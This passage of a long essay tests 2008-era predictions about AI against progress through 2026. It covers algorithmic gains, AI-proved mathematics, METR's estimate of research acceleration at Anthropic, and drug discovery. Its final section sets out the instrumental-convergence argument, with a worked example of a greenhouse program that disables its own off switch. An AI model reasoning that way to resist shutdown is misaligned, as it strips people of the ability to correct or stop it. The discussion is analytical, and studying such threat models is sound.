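With the safety report's figure for compute, the same equation gives a rough answer to the question about Pinker: more computing and better recipes each supplied about half of the progress. Five times as much computing adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 points a year, and better recipes add 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues observed at the frontier. If k and b come from a single Llama family instead of the average, the share due to better recipes ranges from 45 to 67 per cent, depending on the family.

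The true uncertainty is wider than that. Ho and colleagues could not rule out an efficiency gain as low as 1 times, which would mean no progress, or as high as 50 times. Their "recipe" also includes the training data, so some of the apparent gain from better programming may come from better text. Nor can anyone cleanly separate the gains from better design and larger training runs, because some improvements only help in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. One could credit most of that gain to either the design or the size of the run.

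Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague McCandlish said much the same, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* (2026), and added that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Claude needs. Kaplan nevertheless called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers find better methods largely by training trial models, so their computing power also limits how many ideas they can test.

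Pinker can fairly claim that processing power was not enough, since a computer as large as today's would do far worse with the methods of 2012. But he implied that a deeper insight was also needed, presumably into intelligence. Most of the methods that made the difference were ways to keep training stable, choose better data or waste less computation. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, speech or vision into programs, and general methods that could use more computing power had overtaken these programs.

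### Rodney Brooks's four abilities

Brooks's 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum* can be tested more concretely than most forecasts of the time because it named four abilities that any true general intelligence would need: a two-year-old's object recognition, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He thought they would require fundamental breakthroughs, perhaps a new conceptual framework, and might take 10 years or 100.

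**Object recognition.** Neural networks passed a trained person's score on the ImageNet photographs in 2015. The result was weaker evidence of general object recognition than it seemed, because people tend to photograph objects the right way up and in their usual places. In 2019 researchers at MIT published ObjectNet, a set of pictures of household objects at odd angles in unexpected rooms, and leading networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. By 2022 the best networks named more than 80 per cent of the ObjectNet objects correctly.

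In the same issue as Brooks, Koch and Tononi had proposed a harder test, in which a machine is shown a picture and asked to describe concisely what is happening, which objects are present and how they are related. They wrote that no program came close to passing. Current models routinely produce such descriptions. Koch and Tononi meant it as a test of consciousness, which few people would now accept, but it was a good test of seeing.

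Small children can do some visual tasks on which models have done poorly. BabyVision, a benchmark from January 2026, includes tasks such as following a tangled line or matching a shape to its outline. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 50 per cent, below six-year-olds and far below the adult average of 94. Brooks asked only for object recognition, which machines have achieved. At the start of 2026 they had not matched a child's eyesight as a whole, which is a harder goal.

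In language, AI now clearly surpasses a four-year-old. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges chose it 73 per cent of the time.

Children's one remaining advantage over language models is that they learn from far fewer words. A child who hears 10 million words a year, a generous estimate, has heard 40 million by the age of four. GPT-3 trained on text equal to some 225 billion words, more than 5,000 times as many. Nobody knows how children manage with so little. A science of the mind would answer that sort of question, but AI developers got around it by collecting more text.

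**Dexterity.** Robots can now do some impressive things with their hands. In 2024 a two-armed robot at Google DeepMind tied shoelaces, and in 2025 robots from the company Physical Intelligence made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a home they had never been in. But DeepMind's researchers recorded about 26,000 human demonstrations to teach five tasks, while a six-year-old can go from tying laces to fastening buttons to joining building bricks with hardly any instruction.

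Brooks returned to the subject in September 2025, in an essay called "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity". Companies were training humanoid robots largely on videos of people at work, which show what hands look like but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match. In January 2026 he predicted that robots in actual use would remain far less dexterous than human hands for at least another ten years. Brooks runs a company that makes robots without humanoid hands, so he has a stake in the argument, but the evidence up to then supported him, and robots had not met this condition.

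Psychologists test whether children realise that other people can hold false beliefs. If Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away, most children from about four know that Sally will look in the basket. Language models learned to answer such questions, but in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the questions could still make GPT-3.5 answer wrongly. It predicted that someone looking at a transparent bag of popcorn would believe the bag held chocolate because of its label.

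In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to language models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse on faux pas, which children usually learn to recognise a little after the age of eight. In a typical story, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, unaware that the friend has just bought them. When asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it could not be sure. When the researchers asked whether the visitor more likely knew or did not know, it answered correctly, so it had drawn the right inference but been too cautious to state it.

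Models find written stories easier than live dealings with people who want something. In 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in its office, and staff talked it into so many discounts that it lost money. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* later persuaded a similar system to give away much of its stock. An eight-year-old might not have run the shop any better. Models have probably met Brooks's condition in conversation, but the evidence is weaker for situations where they must judge over days or weeks whom to trust.

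The order in which AI gained these abilities counts against the view that theory had to come first. Engineers had exact equations for the movement of a robot arm long before 2008, and nobody had anything comparable for conversation or tact, yet conversation came first. The most likely reason is that people had put an enormous amount of text and many photographs on the internet, but almost no data on how things feel to the touch.

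### Hofstadter and Aaronson change their minds

Hofstadter remained skeptical for a long time. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. They got the answer October 2016. He took such answers as proof that the system was hollow beneath its flashy surface.

A year later Hofstadter told an interviewer that it was "a very traumatic experience" to see some of his core beliefs about the world collapse. He said he had always thought that computers could match people in principle, but the goal had seemed so distant that he did not worry about it. Now he thought about it every day and expected machines to eclipse humanity soon. The reason he gave for his surprise bears directly on whether AI needed a theory of the mind, though his distress is not evidence of danger. He had spent his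 career arguing that minds depend on loops, in which a system represents and acts on itself. Signals in a language model pass through the layers in one direction only. He would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network, and said of his own puzzlement, "that just shows that I'm naive". He added that the human mind was perhaps less mysterious and complex than he had imagined.

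He may have conceded slightly too much. Each word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next, which forms a kind of loop outside the network. But no one added this loop to satisfy a theory of the self.

Scott Aaronson, who later argued with Pinker in favour of larger models, was also a doubter at first. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) guessed that human-level AI would be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. His main reason came from his work in the theory of computation, where he had learned to approach a question nobody could answer by looking for an easier one that had to be answered first. He saw many such questions still open in AI. Allen and Greaves also assumed, three years later, that questions like these had to be answered first.

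Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, objected in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. A problem feels hard to anyone without the solution, whether it is five years off or a hundred. Yudkowsky pointed out that heavier-than-air flight still looked fifty years away, or impossible, when it was five years away. He claimed only that nobody could tell how far away AI was, not that it was near. His was the better argument in 2008, and it has aged better than any of the predicted dates.

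In June 2022 Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. By then there were real systems to experiment on, and the easier questions he had expected someone to answer first were mostly still open. In November 2026, after a run of AI proofs in mathematics, Mowshowitz quoted Aaronson's reaction in *AI #196* (2026): "HOLY SHIT", four times over.

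## How far does faster thinking speed up research?

Aaronson was reacting to proofs, and Kelly's objection should matter least in mathematics. Kelly held that thinking is only part of research and that experiments set the pace. Mathematicians need no experiments, AI researchers run theirs on computers, and biologists have to wait for cells to divide and patients to recover. If Kelly was right, AI should have sped up mathematics most and medicine least, with AI research in between. That is roughly what had happened by the end of 2026, though the speed-up in AI research, which matters most to the dispute about an intelligence explosion, is hard to measure.

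### Mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether, under these equations, a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, at which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. The question was one of six Millennium Prize problems still open in 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

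On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all of them. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion, in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once and found a proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to a singularity. Writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

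OpenAI ran ten thousand agents for 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 years of continuous work. The agents needed only a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code. The result doesn't refute Kelly's argument, because all his examples came from fields that need experiments, but his argument clearly has little force in mathematics.

People did some of the thinking too. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, decided when to move agents to it, and used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The origin of the main idea is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof used a method similar to theirs, although the company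 said its model had solved the problem without viscosity by a totally different method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. If the main idea came from people, the 88 hours do not include the time they spent finding it.

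Buckmaster and Alpöge later used AI heavily to prove that a singularity can form without an outside force. They released the proof on 20 November, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company tried. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that most problems got a single prompt. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to certain hard problems, and the solution to a problem about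 operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

This is a success rate of about 9 per cent, which is hard to interpret without knowing which problems the model failed to solve. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), wanted OpenAI to publish those problems as well. More attempts might solve many of them if they are much like the solved ones, but three more hours of computing would probably not help if they need different kinds of ideas.

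Checking the results soon took longer than finding them. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the other manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field. He thought seven of them mattered, and only one had a Lean proof. He expected mathematicians to need time to accept the results. Lean shortens this stage a good deal, because nobody has to search a checked proof for mistakes. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, and people who want to use the result have to understand it.

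Kelly predicted in 2008 that an AI would ask questions no human would ask. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions in the batch itself, because those questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

### AI research

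An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Small trials may take hours and a full training run can take months, and both draw on the same limited supply of chips. Hawkins made a related argument in 2008. He ruled out a runaway process because he thought intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so even a very well-designed machine would still have to learn.

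The best evidence on how much AI speeds up this kind of research comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

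METR supported this number publicly by measuring how fast Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on the index that Kaplan used to compare OpenAI's models. It found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including the newest models, which Anthropic had not released, raised the estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company had put the speed-up at 1.7 in the technical document for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5.

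Comparing two rates this way assumes that equal steps on the index represent equal progress, which is the kind of assumption Notes from the Circus objected to. METR also said its figure might be too high because the index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the figure could equally be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently and that the index had sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

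The cause of the speed-up matters more to the argument than its exact size. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. METR would not have expected this, because improvements tend to get harder to find and much of the past progress came from larger training runs. A big acceleration had therefore seemed to need a remarkable increase in some other input, which appears to have been AI labour.

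Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Besides the test scores, METR saw data on training efficiency, staff surveys, code records and internal forecasts, and it interviewed about 15 people. It gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment about the point on which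 Kelly and his critics disagree.

Anthropic's own staff gave far higher estimates. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered them quickly and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. The two figures can still both be true, because by the formula used for Kelly's argument, making 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged makes the whole project about twice as fast.

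There is a similar gap in the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies for research. Suppose that a researcher used to spend half the time coding, and that every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding would then only double the amount of research, and with it the amount of code. The eightfold rise is inconsistent with these assumptions. If the new code is as good as the old, research must be able to use more code than before, and Kwa concluded from several standard economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Other people at METR disagreed with him. One reader suggested that teams can now try out more ideas in code but find good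 ones about as often as they used to.

### Ideas and first attempts

Deciding what to do seems to be the work that AI has sped up least. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment when choosing goals. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, came to a similar view in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks its employees had done and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of staff. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

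The kinds of mistake are more informative than the scores. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to improve itself, because it has to recognise when a different approach is better. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Epoch AI tested publicly available models, while METR's estimate depends partly on stronger models inside Anthropic, so some of these faults may already be smaller in those.

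In mathematics, AI can get around this weakness in a way that isn't possible in most research. When a model can try 4,000 problems and a computer can check the proofs, it matters little if nine attempts in ten fail. A model needs better judgment when it has to choose one expensive training run from many.

### A single speed-up or an explosion

Doubling the pace of research once is a big change, but an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to shorten the time to the next. The table shows three ways research could proceed after the doubling METR found. It gives the number of months each step would take, where a step is the amount of progress that used to take Anthropic two years.

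| | Old pace | Latest step | Next step | Step after that | Following step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements get harder to find | 24 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| The pace stays at its new level | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Each step halves the time for the next | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

METR's measurement fits all three rows, because they differ only in what comes after it. The last three steps would take nearly five years in the top row and less than a year in the bottom one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models that predict something like the bottom row, with many years of progress in a few months. Clear evidence for the bottom row would be a second doubling of the pace that took less time than the first, without a matching rise in computing or staff.

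Whether that can happen depends on how much more of the work AI takes over. In the earlier example, AI did 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster. Making it infinitely fast at the same tasks would raise the overall speed-up only from about 2 to 2.2. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do at least 90 per cent of the work, including much of the judgment that models now lack. Otherwise, it would have to cut the time researchers spend waiting for training runs. Better models can cut some of that time, for example by choosing smaller and more revealing trials, as Kelly's critics said a superior thinker would.

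METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data would stop progress within the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helped human researchers and did not yet contribute much on its own, though there were signs that this would change soon.

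Hawkins's "never" therefore remains untested, but his general reason for it looks weaker now. Models do have to learn from training, as he said, though AI can help make training more efficient. His point implies that each round of improvement takes some minimum time, but it doesn't show that the rounds can't get much shorter.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that this model had probably not met the threshold by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated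 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

Basing a safety rule on an expectation is sensible, because a company that waited for proof would get its warning late. But the filing is a forecast by the people building the models, so citing it as evidence that the acceleration will continue would be circular.

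### Biology and medicine

Working out how proteins fold was part of the overnight revolution that Kelly mocked, and it is AI's best-known success in biology. Since 1994, entrants in a contest called CASP have used amino acid sequences to predict the structures of proteins that experimenters have determined but not yet published. The organisers score the predictions out of 100 and regard about 90 as comparable with experimental results. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Two years later DeepMind published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all known proteins, and in 2024 the project's leaders, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

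In 2024 Victoria Deneke and colleagues used AlphaFold to search for sperm proteins that fit together with two already known to be essential for fertilisation. The search turned up a little-known protein called Tmem81. To find out whether it mattered, the researchers bred zebrafish and mice without it, and the males were infertile. AlphaFold saved them from testing a long list of candidates one at a time, but they still had to wait for the mice to grow up.

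AI can also design proteins that do not exist in nature. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models could do this by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In the laboratory, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets the company tried. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). The result is interesting mainly because GPT-6 was not built to design proteins. RFdiffusion, a specialised program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, had a higher success rate of 19 per cent on five other targets in 2023, but targets differ so much in difficulty that the figures do not show which is better.

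A success rate of 11 per cent can save a laboratory a lot of work. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory has to test about 300 to be 95 per cent sure of getting at least one that does:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

At a success rate of 11 per cent, 26 designs are enough. *Think Twice* predicted this sort of gain. But laboratories test many designs side by side, so going from 300 to 26 saves more money than time. Binding to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine, because a protein that binds perfectly in a dish may be useless or harmful in a patient.

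Kelly's argument is strongest for drug trials. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a protein involved in scarring of the lungs and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. The project took about 18 months to produce a candidate ready for animal testing, in early 2021. In a later trial with 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. On 9 September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The company calls it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

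The project will then have taken 10 or 11 years. AI helped most in the first year and a half, and eliminating that period would have shortened the project by only about a seventh. To finish the project ten times faster, in line with Amodei's forecast for biology, AI would also have had to cut the remaining nine years or so to about one. One drug from a project that began in 2019, with much less capable AI, is weak evidence of what is possible now. A better system might choose drugs that fail less often. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so this could greatly increase the number of new medicines without shortening any trial. Kelly does not consider that possibility in his essay, though it fits his view that progress would be faster but not instant.

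Elsewhere in biology, AI has mostly sped up reading and analysis. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, a system built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, after doing in hours the reading and data analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months. The possible treatment must still go through the same slow trials as any other.

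A survey suggests that such queues are getting longer. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. Nearly half used it every day, and they said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls this the new validation bottleneck.

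Seven hours is 17.5 per cent of a 40-hour week. If scientists put all the time they saved into more research of the same kind, they would get about 1.2 times as much done, which is useful but far from revolutionary. These savings are self-reported, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The backlog is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it can grow even while testing speeds up if new ideas arrive faster still. Even so, this is the pattern we would expect if Kelly was right, and it would be hard to explain if thinking had been the slow part of most research.

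### What each side expects next

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extended this kind of argument to the whole economy in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compared AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and took about forty years to learn to rearrange their buildings and their work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treated progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate processes. They thought adoption would be particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples was a program for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

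Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that more research would mean proportionately faster progress. The number of papers on AI was doubling in less than two years, but researchers tended to crowd around popular ideas, as they had in the decades when most neglected neural networks. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI might improve its own methods without limit. They thought it more likely that AI would gradually take on more of AI development, with no single moment when it began to improve itself, and that its economic effects would take decades to arrive.

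Epoch AI's finding that models reuse existing ideas supports their worry about crowding. METR's estimate fits their view less well, because it suggests that automation had doubled the pace of progress at one leading company within about a year. They could answer that METR measured how quickly models improved on well-specified tasks, and did not show that hospitals or factories were changing twice as fast. That answer is fair, but it defends their view of the economy better than their view of AI research.

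Mowshowitz uses the same report to argue for rapid acceleration. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without human help, less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

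Anthropic's figures for the length of task that AI can handle alone show how much such extrapolations depend on their starting point. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company says this length now doubles every four months, where it used to double every seven. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about 4 minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, managed 12 hours. The length doubled about every 2.7 months between the first two models and about every four months between the last two. Judging by these three models alone, progress would seem to have slowed, but three points are too few to support either a slowdown or a speedup.

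The two forecasts should diverge quite soon. If each step halves the time for the next, as in the bottom row of the table, Anthropic would match its last year of progress by about the spring of 2027, and people would be handing over decisions about which experiments to run. If the pace has only settled at a higher level, the same progress would take until the autumn, and people would still be making most of those decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect something closer to the slower case, with most workplaces lagging well behind the laboratories in either case. The difference hardly matters for rentosertib, because even on Todd's dates the drug would still be in its trial when Claude took over the research.

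## Can a machine with no mind and no wish to dominate be dangerous?

Some sceptics saw no danger in superintelligence, however soon it might arrive. Searle argued in his October 2014 review that a computer cannot be malicious because it is not conscious. Pinker thought that people who feared AI were projecting a primate's drive for dominance onto machines. In November 2014, Rodney Brooks reached much the same conclusion from his experience of building robots.

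They shared a premise that none of them spelled out. It was roughly that a machine will do large-scale harm only if it wants to hurt or rule people, and that it will want neither unless someone builds the wish into it. Machines may well have no such wish, but critics of this premise denied that a machine needs one to be dangerous.

### Brooks on robots and malice

Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He made his case in a post on the website of his next company, Rethink Robotics, which Robohub republished as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Well-known people from the technology business, most of them not AI researchers, had been warning about malevolent AI. Brooks told his readers to relax, because it was a mistake to worry about this "anytime in the next few hundred years".

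Brooks accepted that deep learning had made real progress. A network could recognize a cat in a photograph, or detect when a rising temperature in a jet engine meant that something was about to fail. But it did not know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It could not explain how it had reached its answer, identify when the answer would apply or work out what would follow if the answer were false. It also had no intentions. Brooks thought a malevolent machine would need this kind of knowledge, these abilities and intentions, as well as an understanding of what people want and how they behave.

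His most vivid evidence came from his own products. He suggested that the Roomba had perhaps more volition than any other robot, since most robots either repeated one task or had a person directing them. A Roomba started on schedule, steered around moved furniture, avoided the stairs and circled over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer picked up the sound of grit. Yet its program had no representation of people or houses, and it treated a person as another obstacle. Baxter, a factory robot from Rethink, stopped when it bumped into someone, but it did not connect that person with the person who had trained it.

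Brooks did not expect faster computers to close the gap. Winged aircraft had flown for more than a century before engineers made one land on a branch like a bird, which they did by working out the mathematics of stalling. To turn on people successfully, a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, enough insight into people to outwit them, and hands or other tools better than theirs. Brooks thought each of these would be much harder than the landing and would most likely take centuries. With spectacular luck, he wrote, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

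In January 2015, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks traced exaggerated views of AI to the common error of seeing a machine do one thing well and assuming it has the wider competence of a person who can do the same thing.

Language models have acquired several of the abilities that Brooks found missing in much less than thirty years. They can explain how cats, dogs and salamanders are related and reason about what would follow if a statement were false. His forecast about a lizard's intentionality is hard to score because nobody has a test for it. He was right that hands would take longer, but he had allowed for "other tools", and a program connected to the internet can use other computers as tools.

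Brooks's argument about dates was weak even in 2014. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found no difference between experts' predictions and other people's. Brooks concluded that nobody knew when it would come, then in the next paragraph told everyone to relax because it was so far away. Sotala pointed out the inconsistency in a comment that MIRI quotes. MIRI added that a distant date would be little comfort if making AI safe took even longer, for example if AI were 200 years away and safe AI 250.

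The Roomba example also proves less than Brooks wanted. A Roomba is harmless because it is small and weak, and its ignorance of people does not make it safer. Factories put fences around ordinary industrial robots because those machines are just as ignorant of people and strong enough to kill them. Brooks could fairly answer that such accidents stay small because someone can turn the machine off. To do harm on a large scale, a machine would have to stop people from turning it off, and it is not obvious why a machine without ambition would try.

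### Why a harmless goal might lead to harm

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro offered a reason in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He imagined a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he argued, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of these would help it to play and win more chess. Bostrom generalised the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and again in his 2014 book. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as aims that would serve almost any final goal. This is the claim of instrumental convergence, and the argument from it to danger runs roughly as follows:

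1. A capable agent chooses the actions that it expects to advance its goal most.
2. Whatever the goal is, the agent can usually do more to advance it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources and ability.
3. The agent therefore has a reason to secure these things, even though nobody asked it to.
4. People will sometimes want to switch it off, change its goal or use the same resources themselves.
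5. Unless its goal or some other limit gives enough weight to what people want, the agent has a reason to stop them.
6. If it is much more capable than they are, it will probably succeed.

Searle and Pinker could be right that machines lack consciousness and ambition without refuting a single step.

A simple example shows how the reason arises. Suppose that a program has to keep a greenhouse full of tomatoes alive until harvest. The plants have a 95 per cent chance of surviving if the program runs throughout and a 50 per cent chance if it does not. The program estimates a 10 per cent chance that the owner will switch it off to save electricity. If it leaves the switch alone, the plants' chance of survival is

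0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

The tomatoes have a 95 per cent chance of surviving if the program disables its off switch, and a 90.5 per cent chance if it doesn't. A program that ranks its options only by the tomatoes' survival will therefore disable the switch, even though its own existence doesn't count in the ranking. If the owner had a second program ready that would do the job equally well, the first would have no reason to disable the switch.

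### What the argument assumes

The greenhouse program has one fixed goal, compares possible futures by that goal alone, and includes its own off switch in its model of the world. Many systems lack at least one of these features. A thermostat has something like a goal but does not plan. Deep Blue planned very well, but only about chess positions, so its calculations could not represent someone unplugging it. Language models can plan and describe an off switch, but nobody has shown that they have one steady goal. Training may instead give them many habits for different situations, and a model that pursues a task persistently may pursue nothing once the task is over.

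It is also uncertain how far the second step of the argument holds. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, keeping one's options open is the best strategy for most goals. For example, if a machine can bring about any of ten outcomes while it is running and only one other when it is off, and its favourite is picked at random from the eleven, it has a ten in eleven chance of doing better by staying on. But developers do not pick goals at random, and training could favour goals that include obeying the operator.

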